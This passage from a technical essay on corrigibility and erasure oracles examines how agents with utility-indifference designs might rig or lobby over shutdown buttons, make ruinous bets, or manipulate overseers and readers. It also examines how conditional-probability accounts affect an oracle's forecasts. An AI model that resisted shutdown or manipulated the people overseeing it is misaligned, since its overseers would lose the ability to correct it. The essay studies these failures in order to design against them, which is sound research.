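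- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that it will refuse.

The email explains all this without revealing which case it is. The agent treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal and refusing as evidence that there is one. It prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and before the email arrived, the expected loss from one was only $600,000.

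Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might stop an agent from rigging its button, but they leave this to future work. An agent that reasons by intervention, for example, would suppose that something outside its plan kept the button unpressed. The coin would still have an even chance of landing heads, so building the arm would be worth 5, no more than watching.

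### An event the agent cannot influence

Armstrong's random event is another way to block the drive. In Fallenstein's model of it, the button's signal travels along a very reliable but imperfect wire, and the agent's goal changes only if the button is pressed and the signal gets through. With suitable compensation, the agent plans as if the signal will fail whenever the button is pressed.

The agent then gains nothing from the lottery device. One time in ten million, the ticket wins and the button stays unpressed. Otherwise the ticket loses, the device presses the button, and the agent supposes that the signal fails. The wire is independent of the lottery, so the ticket has still lost, and the agent gives the jackpot its true probability. Fallenstein could not find a way to rebuild the drive under these conditions, but did not prove that none exists. If the agent could influence the wire,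 it could rebuild the drive by arranging for the signal to fail only when the ticket wins.

But the agent will still make ruinous bets. Suppose the wire fails once in 10^100 times. The agent makes sure something will press the button, then offers a businessperson a deal. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if the signal fails, the businessperson pays it ten times as much. The businessperson accepts and takes everything. The agent knew this would happen, but it chooses as if the wire will fail.

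An oracle that only answers questions is less exposed to such bets. It earns a reward only when nobody has read its answer, so nobody can have accepted a bet it proposed. But the investor could still lose money if she sells her shares because of a forecast of 0.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* discusses the bets as one of two faults. In its version, a hidden mechanism very occasionally blocks the button or presses it automatically, and the AI's actions affect its utility only on those occasions. If people try to press the button and find it blocked, they might then try to destroy the AI with bombs. The AI is planning for exactly this situation, so it has a reason to manipulate them beforehand. The post attributes both problems to the fact that the AI ignores most of the actual probability.

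Armstrong remarks in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (2017) that a world where people try to change an AI's goal and fail would be odd. They might try again, attempt to shut the AI down, or panic because something so improbable has happened. Changing the AI's goal rather than its beliefs does not prevent such reactions. In the earlier example of alarmed staff, the oracle would still answer 70 even if a perfect definition of a miracle excluded every intruder.

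### When people are certain to press the button

An agent that can perfectly predict the button press runs into the division by zero that Armstrong warned about. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an AI that runs a car factory. The AI gets a utility of 2 for each petrol car it makes until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. It always gets 1 for each electric car. The AI can use some of its capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

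The simulated AI often knows for certain that people will press the button at the next step. The compensation used by Soares and colleagues then depends on the AI's expected utility given that people don't press the button, which is undefined. Holtman had the simulator use zero for any undefined value, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The AI lobbied for people to press the button later, which the compensation was supposed to prevent. Holtman adds that no other constant would have worked.

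He then removed the conditions from the formula, so it used ordinary expected values. The AI no longer lobbied when lobbying had little effect, but when lobbying was more effective, it lobbied for people to press the button earlier. This was because the formula recalculated the last step before the press, in which the AI had lobbied and built nine petrol cars. These cars were worth 18 under the normal reward and −18 under the new one, which gave the AI a spurious bonus of 36. Because the AI valued early rewards more than later ones, it lobbied to get this bonus as soon as possible.

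The simulator also reproduced the arm that presses the button after a lost bet. Winning doubled the AI's production for one step, and losing cut it to zero. With the compensation from Soares and colleagues, the AI gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tested, from 30% to 70%. With his own design, it gambled only when the probability was at least 50%, so it was responding to the real odds.

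In his design, once somebody has pressed the button, the AI calculates the reward it would expect from that point under its normal reward function and under the new one, and receives the difference as compensation. Both calculations start from a situation that has actually occurred, so the AI never has to suppose that nobody pressed the button or condition on an event of probability zero.

### Sorting worlds by what people would have chosen

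Armstrong's stratified indifference is another attempt to stop an AI from exploiting a lottery. In his example, people are equally likely to give the AI goal u or goal v. The AI has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, it can use the money to raise the chosen goal's value to 1. Otherwise, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5.

Suppose the AI arranges for people to choose goal u if and only if the ticket wins. Then u is worth 1 whenever they choose it. If the compensation raises v to match, the AI can expect a utility of 1, although it will probably lose the lottery.

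Stratified indifference first sorts the possible worlds by which goal people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. It then judges every action by that goal, whatever people choose in the end. Under the default action, u is worth 0.1 on average in the worlds sorted under u, and v is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in the worlds sorted under v. The two plans compare as follows:

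- **Default:** 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325.
- **Rigged choice:** 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the ticket wins in a world sorted under v, people now choose u, so the AI spends the money on u and v stays at 0.5.

Under this method, the AI is worse off if it rigs people's choice. However, the method ties the AI's goal to what people would have chosen, even if they actually choose something else. One commenter pointed out that people would probably not shut down an AI that did nothing, so if the AI does something alarming and they press the shutdown button, it may ignore them. Armstrong agreed with this reading.

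His later post, *the best value indifference method so far*, instead considers an AI that is unsure which of several reward functions is right. The method cancels any change that the AI's own actions would make to the average probabilities of those functions. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the AI arranges for the first to be selected only if it wins a one-in-a-million lottery. If it loses, it receives a mixture of the two that keeps their average weights at one half each.

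Armstrong notes that this AI does not act as if anything unlikely were true, so its bets are accurate. This is an improvement for a machine that acts in the world, but an erasure oracle has to act as if an unlikely event were certain, or it would regain its motive to manipulate its readers.

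## Whether the formal accounts differ when the probability is tiny but not zero

Popper functions, tiers and limits can all supply a conditional probability where the ratio formula has none. But with a hundred coins in the device, the ratio formula does give an answer, which is about 0. If a designer cannot make erasures common, a different theory of conditional probability will help with the investor's forecast only if it gives a different answer in this case too.

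### How the accounts translate into one another

Any list of tiers gives a Popper function, as Halpern notes, if each probability comes from the first tier that allows for the condition. If there are finitely many possible worlds, the translation also works in reverse:

1. Find the smallest event to which the Popper function gives probability 1. The probabilities within it form the first tier.
2. Suppose that this event did not happen, and find the smallest event that then has probability 1. This gives the second tier.
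3. Continue until the worlds that remain no longer form an admissible condition.

In the running example, moving the intruder to a lower tier changed the answer from about 0 to 100. The matching Popper function gives the intruder a probability of zero but can still be conditioned on "someone tampered with the device." It too gives 100 for the investor's question and 0 for a user's question about tampering.

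Blume and colleagues stated the finite result without proof. Peter Hammond proved it in 1994 for the case where one can condition on every event except the impossible one, and Halpern extended it to other sets of conditions. The result covers only lists in which each tier gives probability 1 to some event to which all the earlier tiers give probability 0. Other lists hold information that no Popper function represents. For example, suppose the first tier gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and the second gives heads a probability of 1. Someone with these beliefs prefers a dollar on heads to a dollar on tails, but prefers any larger prize on tails to the dollar on heads.

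In 1986, Wolfgang Spohn proved a similar result for infinitely many worlds. It requires countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Halpern gives an example, essentially due to Stalnaker, in which the result fails without this assumption. Someone picks a whole number, and given that it lies in a particular finite set, each member of that set is equally likely. A Popper function can describe this, but a list of tiers would need a tier that gave every number the same positive probability, and infinitely many such probabilities add up to more than 1.

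The results also require that any event that includes an admissible condition is admissible. Suppose an oracle compares four explanations only two at a time. It considers the third twice as likely as the first, the second twice as likely as the fourth, the first and second equally likely, and the third and fourth equally likely. These comparisons break none of the three axioms, because no condition includes another. But the first three imply that the third explanation is four times as likely as the fourth, which contradicts the last comparison, so no list of tiers fits them all. An oracle that learned each comparison separately could have this inconsistency.

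Infinitesimals can replace tiers too. With three tiers, the combined measure is

(1 − ε − ε²) × first tier + ε × second tier + ε² × third tier,

where ε is infinitesimal. Halpern counts two representations as equivalent if they rank every pair of bets the same way. On a finite space, every list of tiers has an equivalent infinitesimal measure, and every infinitesimal measure has an equivalent list. On an infinite space, only the first half holds. If every whole number has probability ε, a bet on any three numbers is better than a bet on any two, and no list of tiers reproduces all such preferences. Requiring countable additivity doesn't restore the match, so infinitesimal probability is the more general account.

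Equivalent measures can still differ on whether events are independent. Suppose two erasure devices each erase an answer with probability ε. They are independent if the probability that both do so is ε², but not if it is ε³. The two measures rank all bets alike and correspond to the same tiers, so a designer cannot determine from the tiers alone whether her devices are independent.

In 1994, Vann McGee showed that for every Popper function there is an infinitesimal measure whose conditional probabilities differ from it by at most an infinitesimal. He concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because an infinitesimal difference can determine which option is better. If heads has probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal, a one-dollar bet on heads is slightly better than the same bet on tails, but the corresponding Popper function gives both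 sides probability 1/2.

The choice between the accounts matters for an oracle when the real-valued probability of E is zero, because under the erasure reward only the infinitesimal measure then gives it a reason to report its forecast. When the probability is 2^-100, the oracle has a reason to report it under either account.

Brickhill and Horsten strengthen McGee's theorem for the infinitesimal probabilities they build from finite samples. Every Popper function is infinitely close to one of these measures, and vice versa, but the two sometimes need different sets of outcomes. In their construction, no single outcome can be infinitely less likely than another, so they represent each possibility by an infinite set of outcomes. They also show how to order the probabilities lexicographically, but they prove this only for measures that give all outcomes equal weight.

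They take the agreement as evidence that all three accounts capture an intuitive idea of probability, much as the agreement between different definitions of an algorithm suggested that mathematicians had found the right concept. The agreement is a reasonable argument for trusting the accounts, but it also gives a designer less reason to hope that one of them will succeed where the others fail.

### The running example under each account

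Equivalence alone does not show that the accounts agree with the ratio formula. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, helps to settle this for functions that take conditional probability as basic. He classifies them by how they treat the "critical zone", which contains conditions that are logically consistent but have probability zero:

- **Carnap's system** has no critical zone, because only contradictions have probability zero.
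- **The Unit system** gives every statement probability 1 under any condition in the zone.
- **Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's system**, from 1940, has ordinary probabilities under every consistent condition.
- **Popper's system** allows ordinary probabilities under some conditions in the zone and probability 1 for everything under others.
- **Van Fraassen's system** adds one function to Popper's, which gives every statement probability 1 under all conditions.

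If E were in the critical zone, an oracle using the Unit system would be certain both that the share price would be 100 and that it would be 0, because it adds E to its beliefs without giving any of them up. Under Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's system, the oracle would always have a usable set of probabilities. Popper's system lets a designer decide that some conditions are too absurd to suppose.

These choices affect only the critical zone. In all five systems, the ratio formula follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities whenever P(E) is positive. (Van Fraassen's extra function is no exception, since it gives every statement probability 1.)

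The same is true of tiers if N and B share the first one, because that tier already allows for an erasure. It is also true of limits. When P(E) is positive, a small enough change in the probabilities changes their ratio only slightly, so any sequence of measures that approaches the oracle's actual probabilities leads to the ordinary answer.

The table compares the forecasts. In the first three columns of answers, the intruder has his usual prior of 10^-12, in the same tier as N. In the last column, the oracle has ruled him out as well.

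| Account | q = 10^-5 | q = 2^-100 | q = 0 | q = 0, no intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio formula | 99.999995 | about 0 | exactly 0 | undefined |
| Popper function | 99.999995 | about 0 | exactly 0 | anything from 0 to 100, as the designer chooses |
| Tiers | 99.999995 | about 0 | exactly 0 | depends on the first lower tier that allows E |
| Limits | 99.999995 | about 0 | exactly 0 | depends on the sequence |
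| Intervention | 99.9999999999 | 99.9999999999 | 99.9999999999 | 100 |

None of the three formal accounts prevents domination as long as N and B keep fixed positive priors. To get 100 at q = 2^-100, a designer has to either change the priors (for example, by moving the intruder to a lower tier) or impose the erasure by intervention.

The formal accounts are needed only in the last column, where the probability is exactly zero. Trésor and Lukashchuk explain that the axioms of probability don't determine an answer there because they don't distinguish an event of probability zero from the impossible event.

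Limits have a further problem if the oracle narrows the condition instead of changing its probabilities. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) proves that the result need not be a conditional probability distribution. For example, suppose a dart lands somewhere between 0 and 1, and the oracle must assume it landed at exactly 0. Given only that the dart landed within a thousandth of 0, the probability that it landed at exactly 0 is zero, and the same is true within a millionth. The limit is therefore also zero, although the probability should be one under the oracle's assumption.

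Economists have another argument for the ratio formula when P(E) is positive. Dynamic consistency requires that a person who learns E still wants to do what she had planned to do if E happened. Ortoleva notes that this requirement, together with standard assumptions about preferences, implies that she must use the ratio formula for any event of positive probability. A theory that gives a different answer at 2^-100 therefore has to give up dynamic consistency or one of those assumptions. *Inertial Updating* (2023) describes the axiom behind conditional probability systems, which are close relatives of Popper functions. That axiom implies dynamic consistency and extends the same idea to events of probability zero.

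### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

One way to make the accounts differ is to count every probability below some threshold as zero. The investor's question would then move to the last column of the table, where the designer can choose the answer. The effect on the running example depends on where she puts the threshold:

- At 10^-40, nothing relevant changes, and the oracle still answers about 0.
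- At 10^-20, a lucky run of heads counts as impossible but the intruder does not. The oracle answers exactly 0.
- At 10^-10, the run of heads and the intruder both count as impossible. The answer can then be anything from 0 to 100.

No threshold gives 100 without a further rule, such as a ranking of the two explanations.

A bare threshold is also incoherent. A hundred fair coins can land in 2^100 sequences, each with a probability of about 8 × 10^-31. A threshold of 10^-20 would set all of these probabilities to zero, so they would add up to zero. But one of the sequences has to happen, so they must add up to 1. With a lower threshold, the same contradiction arises with more coins.

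The oracle can reach an absurd conclusion if it divides the ordinary worlds by their exact sequence of heads and tails but treats the intruder as a single possibility. Every ordinary world then falls below 10^-20, while the intruder, at 10^-12, stays above it, so the oracle becomes certain of an intruder before anyone asks it to suppose anything. If it instead grouped the ordinary worlds into "all heads" and "not all heads", it would remain almost certain that there was no intruder.

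Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this approach "inescapably partition-sensitive", because people who use it will act differently depending on how they describe the world. He adds that they become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and stop caring how good or bad the excluded outcomes are. A designer with a threshold of 10^-10 would see no value in better locks that cut the intruder's probability from 10^-12 to 10^-15.

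She could fix the partition in advance. If it has only two cells, N and B, a threshold of 10^-10 removes B. The oracle rescales the probabilities within N so that they add up to 1, then applies the ratio formula to the erasure and answers 100. The oracle is coherent because this procedure is the same as conditioning on N.

But the result now depends on how the designer partitions the hypotheses. She has to separate the bizarre ones from the ordinary ones without dividing the ordinary ones too finely. She also has to consider how the discarded risks add up. A billion different intruders, each with a probability of 10^-12, together pose a risk of one in a thousand, and a threshold that removes each of them individually removes that entire risk.

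The probability of an erasure depends partly on a guess, as does the one-in-a-trillion probability of an intruder. An erasure has probability 2^-100 if the coins are fair and the device works as intended, but the chance that the device malfunctions is a guess. So if the oracle rounded off only the probabilities that nobody can estimate well, it might have to ignore the erasure as well as the intruder.

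### Giving up the ratio formula

Makinson discusses a more direct departure, which he calls "hyper-revisionary" and credits to a remark by Jonny Blamey. If something happens that a person had given a very low probability, say below 0.01, she might conclude that her probabilities were wrong to begin with. She then adopts a new probability function that makes the event less surprising, and applies the ratio formula to the new function. The result can differ from what the formula gives with her old function, even though the old function gave the event positive probability.

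These functions could change the oracle's answer, but not necessarily for the better. A new function might raise the intruder's prior to one half, which makes the probability of an erasure about 1/4 and leaves the oracle's answer at about 0. Or it might leave that prior unchanged and raise q to 10^-5, so that the oracle answers 99.999995. Both functions make an erasure less surprising, which is all the proposal requires. With the second, the oracle is in effect forecasting for a different device, one with about 17 coins.

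Ortoleva's rule is more definite, because it weighs each model by both its prior and how well it predicted the news. When q is 10^-12 in the running example, the ratio formula gives a forecast of about 67, while Ortoleva's rule, with a threshold of at least 10^-12, selects N outright and gives 100. But Ortoleva's rule switches to B once q falls below about 5 × 10^-13, so it still selects the intruder at 2^-100.

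Ortoleva's theory is also mainly about how people react to news. He developed it partly because experiments had found that people overreact to unexpected events. *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating* (Ortoleva, 2024) reviews it alongside other explanations for departures from Bayesian updating, including biases and mistakes.

Someone who gives up the ratio formula can accept trades that together lose money if an erasure occurs and break even otherwise. Suppose that q is 10^-12 and a woman follows the hyper-revisionary approach. A trader sells her a ticket for 66 cents that pays a dollar if there is no intruder, and promises a refund if there is no erasure. This seems fair to her because her initial probability for N given an erasure is two-thirds. But if an erasure occurs, she switches to a probability function that makes an intruder the likely cause, and she sells the ticket back for a cent.

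The trader gains 65 cents from every erasure and otherwise breaks even. He can guarantee a profit by also selling her, at the price she considers fair, a bet that pays her 50 cents if there is an erasure. However, his profit when there is no erasure is less than a trillionth of a dollar. This fits Weinstein's finding that rare departures lead to only small losses.

Makinson names two other drawbacks. No universal cut-off can settle when to change functions, so people have to judge each case by its context and purpose. The approach also conflicts with a basic postulate of the standard theory of belief revision, which Makinson helped create. Under this postulate, a person who learns something consistent with her beliefs should add it and keep all her existing beliefs. Makinson knew of no work on how to modify the postulate.

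The more serious difficulty for the investor is that the argument for changing functions applies only to events that have happened. Makinson says the argument gives no reason to change functions when we merely entertain a claim to explore its consequences. The investor is only supposing an erasure, so on this reasoning the oracle should keep its original probabilities, and its answer will be close to 0.

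Another of Makinson's proposals, "screened" probability, would give her the number she wants. Under it, every claim keeps its prior probability when the condition is too unbelievable to take seriously. Makinson intends this for conditions of probability zero, but a designer could extend it to conditions of probability 2^-100. The oracle would then answer 99.9999999999, the same as for an intervention.

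This breaks the rule that an event is certain given itself, because an erasure would keep its prior probability even when the oracle was supposed to assume it. It also breaks the rule for multiplying probabilities. Suppose the unbelievable condition is a contradiction and the prior probability of rain is one half. Adding "it will rain" to the contradiction gives another contradiction, so the probability of rain is one half under both conditions. The multiplication rule then gives "rain and rain" a probability of one half times one half, or one quarter, although "rain and rain" is the same event as rain and should have a probability of one half.

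The answer is also right only because an erasure doesn't affect the share price in this example. Suppose instead that investors who read the forecast buy shares and push the price up to 130, when it would be 100 without a forecast. People almost always read the forecast, so the prior expectation is about 130, and a screened oracle would report that number. But the designer introduced the erasure to exclude the forecast's influence on the price.

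## Where a ranking of hypotheses could come from

Suppose an erasure has probability 2^-100. An oracle that has to explain the erasure will forecast a share price of 100 only if it ranks a lucky run of heads above an intruder as the explanation. Tiers and limits can express that ranking but do not supply it. The ranking could come from training, a general preference for simple hypotheses, a list that the designer writes, or a model of how erasures happen.

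### Training

The erasure reward multiplies the benefit of a good answer by P(E). With a hundred coins, 10^15 training episodes would contain about 8 × 10^-16 erasures on average, so the oracle would almost certainly get no feedback about them. If it always answered 0 when the right answer was 100, its total expected squared error over training would be only about 8 × 10^-12.

Feedback about more common events doesn't settle the answer either. Suppose a model, P1, assigns probability 1 to a share price of 100 given E. We can construct a second model, P2, by keeping the probability of every world without an erasure and moving all the probability inside E to worlds where the price is 0. For any event A, the part outside E has the same probability in both models. The part inside E has a probability between 0 and P(E) in each, so the two probabilities for A differ by at most P(E), or 8 × 10^-31.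 Yet the probability of a price of 100 given E is 1 under P1 and 0 under P2. In general, two models whose probabilities differ by at most d on every event can still disagree completely given any condition with probability d or less.

For likelier conditions, the disagreement has a limit:

|P1(A given E) − P2(A given E)| ≤ d / P1(E).

To derive this, let x be P1(A and E) − P2(A and E), let y be P1(not-A and E) − P2(not-A and E), and let c be P2(A given E). Then P1(A given E) − P2(A given E) equals ((1 − c)x − cy) / P1(E). The numerator is a weighted average of x and −y, neither of which can exceed d in size.

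Suppose training brings two models' probabilities for every event to within 10^-15 of each other. Given a condition with probability one in a thousand, their conditional probabilities can differ by at most 10^-12. If the condition has probability 10^-13, they can differ by one percentage point, and if it has probability 10^-15, they can differ completely. To guarantee agreement within one percentage point given a hundred heads in a hundred fair coin flips, the models would have to agree to within 8 × 10^-33 on every event.

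Heitzig lists a similar gap among the open questions about his design. His oracle has to predict how people would react to many possible reports, but it only sees what happens after the report it actually makes.

LawZero's Scientist AI avoids the shortage of feedback by training on questions instead of events. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as a memoryless system that assigns probabilities to statements, given other statements. Bengio and colleagues define its training loss as an average over a chosen distribution of such queries, and require a minimum share of the queries to be about safety. A designer could similarly devote 1% of the queries to erasures, so that 10^13 out of 10^15 queries would be about them.

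But those answers would not be scored against real outcomes. The training target is still the posterior probability, so given the beliefs in the running example, perfect training would teach the oracle to answer 0.

Real training would also be imperfect. Bengio and colleagues count it as a failure if, for example, the predictor gives a claim a probability above 95% when the ideal posterior gives it less than 90%. They argue that such failures become vanishingly rare among users' queries as training continues, but accept that after any finite amount of training the predictor may be overconfident on unusual queries.

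One way to test whether training has settled the answer is to train twenty oracles from different random starting points and ask them all the investor's question. If equally accurate oracles disagree about the erasure, training has not settled the answer. Agreement would be inconclusive, because the oracles may share a preference from another source, such as a bias towards simple explanations. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar search for dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss. Finding none would not prove that such predictors are rare, although finding many would refute that claim.

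### Simplicity

A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to 2^-L, where L is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest such a prior for the Scientist AI because they want a hypothesis to gain or lose weight only according to how well it explains the data. They expect models that contain the machinery for an elaborate harmful plan to make up a small part of the total weight.

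A small part can still be far more than 2^-100. Suppose that describing the bizarre hypothesis takes 60 more bits than describing the ordinary one. Sixty bits are enough to pick six words from a vocabulary of 1,024, such as "intruder controls device and ruins company". The intruder's prior is then 2^-60 times that of the ordinary hypothesis, or about 9 × 10^-19, which is a million times lower than the figure used so far. If he sets off an erasure half the time,

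odds of B to N = (2^-60 × 1/2) / 2^-100 = 2^39,

or about 550 billion to 1. Counting bits gives the same result. The ordinary explanation needs 100 bits to record that every coin landed heads, while the intruder needs 60, plus one for his choice to set off an erasure.

| Number of coins | Odds of B to N | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 2,048 | 99.95 |
| 61 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 70 | 512 to 1 | about 0.2 |
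| 100 | 550 billion to 1 | about 0 |

To keep this intruder's share below 1%, the designer can use at most 54 coins. The oracle's records may not help, because they are equally consistent with there being no intruder and with there being one who has not acted yet.

A hypothesis's description length also depends on the programming language, and can differ between two languages by up to some fixed number of bits. With enough data this difference hardly matters, but nobody has data about erasures this rare. In a language where describing the intruder took 110 extra bits instead of 60, the oracle would answer 99.95 even with a hundred coins. A designer could choose such a language on purpose, but the prior would then no longer be neutral.

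She can partly test a simplicity prior without waiting for an erasure. She asks the oracle how probable each strange hypothesis is, multiplies that by the probability that it would cause an erasure, and compares the result with the probability of a hundred heads. But she can only ask about hypotheses she has thought of, and she can't check whether a probability of 10^-18 is accurate.

The Scientist AI's explanations might help with the first of these problems. One component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could bear on a query, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues argue that if a malicious agent came to dominate the system's explanations of its data, people could discover this by asking for them. The investor might then see "an intruder controls the device" next to her forecast of 0. She would know not to trust the number, though she still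 wouldn't have the right one. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

### Lists written by designers

A designer can instead write down the bizarre hypotheses and lower their probabilities herself. Other people can inspect her list. This fits Bengio and colleagues' design, which requires any choice made outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria.

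Christiano warned in his reply to Stuart Armstrong that "stuff can get weird fast" if designers give an AI a very confident model of the world to eliminate sceptical hypotheses. He gave no example, but the running example suggests several ways this could happen.

One drawback of lowering the prior on an intruder is that the oracle becomes slow to recognise a real one. To keep his share below 1% with a hundred coins, the designer has to cut his prior from 10^-12 to about 2 × 10^-32. Suppose someone then starts predicting the device's test tosses correctly, which an intruder could do every time. With the original prior, the oracle would think an intruder more likely than not after 40 correct predictions. With the new one, it would need 106. Lowering the prior is still better than putting him in a lower tier, where no number of correct predictions could expose him, but it gives him much longer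 to do damage.

The oracle's other beliefs also have to change to fit. Suppose the original 10^-12 came from a one in a thousand chance of a break-in and a one in a billion chance that the burglar would take over the device and plan to ruin the company. The oracle has good evidence about burglaries, so the designer leaves the first figure alone, and the second has to fall to 2 × 10^-29. If a guard then reports a burglar in the server room, the oracle will be almost certain that he won't take over the device to ruin the company, only because the designer wanted a particular answer to a different question.

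Removing one hypothesis also lets another take its place. A second unwanted hypothesis that the designer overlooked when she arranged the tiers would still dominate the answer, even with a prior of 10^-20.

A good test of a list would therefore have two parts. People who did not write the list would invent new bizarre hypotheses and check whether any of them dominated the oracle's answer when it supposed an erasure. They would also give the oracle simulated evidence of a real intruder and measure how much it needed before it believed the intruder was real. A designer who passes the first part by making the oracle more confident will do worse on the second.

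### The design of the device

The designer could describe how the device is meant to work and rank explanations by how far they depart from that description, without having to list every bizarre possibility. Worlds where every part works as intended and the coins happen to land heads come first, then worlds where a part fails, then worlds where somebody interferes. An intruder the designer overlooked would still rank low, because he is not part of the design.

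Ranking functions, which Spohn introduced to represent conditional belief, can express this order. Huber (2014), in *What Should I Believe About What Would Have Been the Case?*, explains them as grades of disbelief. Each event gets a rank, which is either a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity, and a higher rank means stronger disbelief. The rules are:

- An event that must happen has rank 0, and an impossible one has rank infinity.
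- The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks. Huber compares this to the high jump, where only an athlete's best attempt counts, while probabilities add up like goals in ice hockey.
- The rank of A given B is the rank of "A and B" minus the rank of B, as long as B's rank is finite.

A person believes something if its negation has a rank above 0. If two events are independent, the rank of both happening is the sum of their ranks.

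Suppose a faulty part has rank 1 and an intruder rank 2. A coin must land heads or tails, so at least one side has rank 0, and if the coin is fair, both do. A run of a hundred heads therefore has rank 0 + 0 + ... + 0 = 0, and so does a run of a thousand. Given an erasure, luck has rank 0, a fault has rank 1 and the intruder has rank 2. The oracle therefore believes there is no intruder and answers 100, however many coins the device has.

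This result depends on ranks that ignore how improbable a long run of heads is. If the designer instead sets each rank by probability, adding one for every halving, a hundred heads have rank 100. An erasure by the original intruder has rank 41, because its probability, 5 × 10^-13, is about 2^-41. Conditioning on an erasure subtracts 41 from both ranks, which leaves the intruder at 0 and luck at 59, so the oracle again attributes the erasure to the intruder.

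Ranks that ignore the coins also prevent the oracle from learning, because 133 correct predictions of fair tosses have rank 0 too. The designer could compromise by adding one rank for every ten lucky tosses, so that a hundred heads have rank 10 and 133 correct predictions have rank 13. With a rank of 11, the intruder would not affect the investor's forecast, but the oracle would discover him after the predictions. If the investor asked again after that, it would correctly answer 0. But the designer has to fit the intruder's rank between 10 and 13, and with 20 more coins he would determine the answer again. The designer has in effect given him a prior of about 2^-110, which makes the oracle overconfident in the same way as a list does.

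Ranks also can't express a 1% chance of an intruder, so the oracle would need ordinary probabilities as well to give a forecast of 99.

### Testing the order

Huber uses ranks to measure how far a possibility is from the actual world, and proposes a way to test them against observations. He counts the trials in which each possible outcome failed to occur, then subtracts the lowest count from every count. Suppose investigators looked into 100 erasures on similar devices and found that luck caused 70, faulty parts 25 and tampering 5. The counts are then 30, 75 and 95, and subtracting 30 gives 0 for luck, 45 for faults and 65 for tampering. These figures support the designer's order, provided the cases are independent and alike in the way Huber's method requires.

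The result depends on which devices the investigators choose. If the devices had ten coins each, luck would cause most erasures. If they had a hundred, there would be hardly any erasures, and faults or tampering would cause nearly all of them. A designer who relies on the ten-coin records has to argue that they are the right evidence for answering the investor's question, even though they would mislead anyone investigating a real erasure on a hundred-coin device.

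Huber also discusses a more direct test, proposed by the philosopher James Woodward, which is to carry out the supposed intervention and see what follows. The company could withhold forecasts on randomly chosen days and record what happened to the share price. These erasures would have a known cause, so nobody would need to rank the explanations. But Huber points out that this kind of test is about a population of cases. It would show how prices usually respond to a missing forecast, whereas the investor wants to know about one company in one year.

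### How the Scientist AI would handle the question

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the system can withhold a prediction. Before the system releases one, a guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm if the prediction is released with the odds if it is withheld. The predictor therefore routinely has to estimate what would happen if nobody received an answer, which is almost exactly what the investor wants to know. It treats the missing answer as an intervention, so the forecast is again 99.9999999999, and no coins are needed.

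Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor about interventions with examples drawn from parts of causal models and with small artificial cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome. They also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. The predictor can then answer using what it has learned from days when nobody made a forecast, which partly makes up for the missing feedback about erasures.

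Another of their requirements is that supposing the system released a certain prediction may change the predictor's estimates about the future but must not change its estimates about the past. To test this, a tester could ask for the probability that someone broke into the server room last night, then ask again while supposing that the system releases no answer today. If the two probabilities differ, the predictor is treating the supposition as evidence. Testers could run thousands of these checks without any erasures.

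Heitzig notes that the difference between observing and intervening matters only if the predictor models what produces its reports. If people hand it a hypothetical report from outside, observing and intervening give the same result. By the same reasoning, an oracle with no model of the erasure device could not infer from an erasure that there was an intruder. But a capable oracle might use its other knowledge to work out how the device operates.

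This approach requires the oracle to have the right causal model, which observations alone may not identify. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds. Their framework cannot distinguish a model in which the kilogram figure determines the pound figure from one in which the reverse is true. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many extra bits it takes to specify the results of interventions and counterfactuals once the observational probabilities are known. Where the data leave the choice of causal model open, a simplicity prior has to settle it, so the prior can still affect the answer.

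Interventions on the system's own output also cover only some questions. If a user states a condition about the world, such as the absence of powerful AI systems, the Scientist AI uses ordinary conditional probability. Its prior gives every causal model some weight, so a strange model may make the condition possible when no ordinary one does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes guardrails for inconsistent conditions, where several answers would be equally valid. Those guardrails might not catch domination, because a condition with a tiny positive probability is consistent and has exactly one correct answer, even if that answer comes almost entirely from a bizarre hypothesis. These questions also involve no device, so a device's design can't determine which explanations come first.

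## How language models respond to improbable premises

A user without an erasure device has to state her condition in words, and the wording affects what a language model has to explain. Suppose the investor wants a forecast of what happens if parliament bans her company's main product, and the model gives a ban a 1 in 100,000 chance. She could write "suppose that parliament has banned the product", or she could paste in an invented news report of the ban.

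People write "suppose" about things they know to be false, so the word gives the model almost no evidence about parliament. The model might still wonder why she is asking, but it can take the ban as given. A news report does need an explanation, because somebody wrote it. Either parliament really has banned the product or someone made the report up, perhaps to test the model. Say that one prompt in 1,000 is a test, that one test in 100 uses this story, and that one prompt in ten would contain the report if the ban were real. The two explanations then have these weights:

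- **Real ban:** 10^-5 × 10^-1 = 10^-6
- **Test:** 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5

A test is ten times as likely as a ban. The arithmetic is the same as in the running example, with a test in place of the intruder. The problem also resembles the worry that a predictor will attribute an implausibly good research report to a manipulative AI. The model would be right to doubt the report of a ban, but the investor wanted a forecast for a world with a ban.

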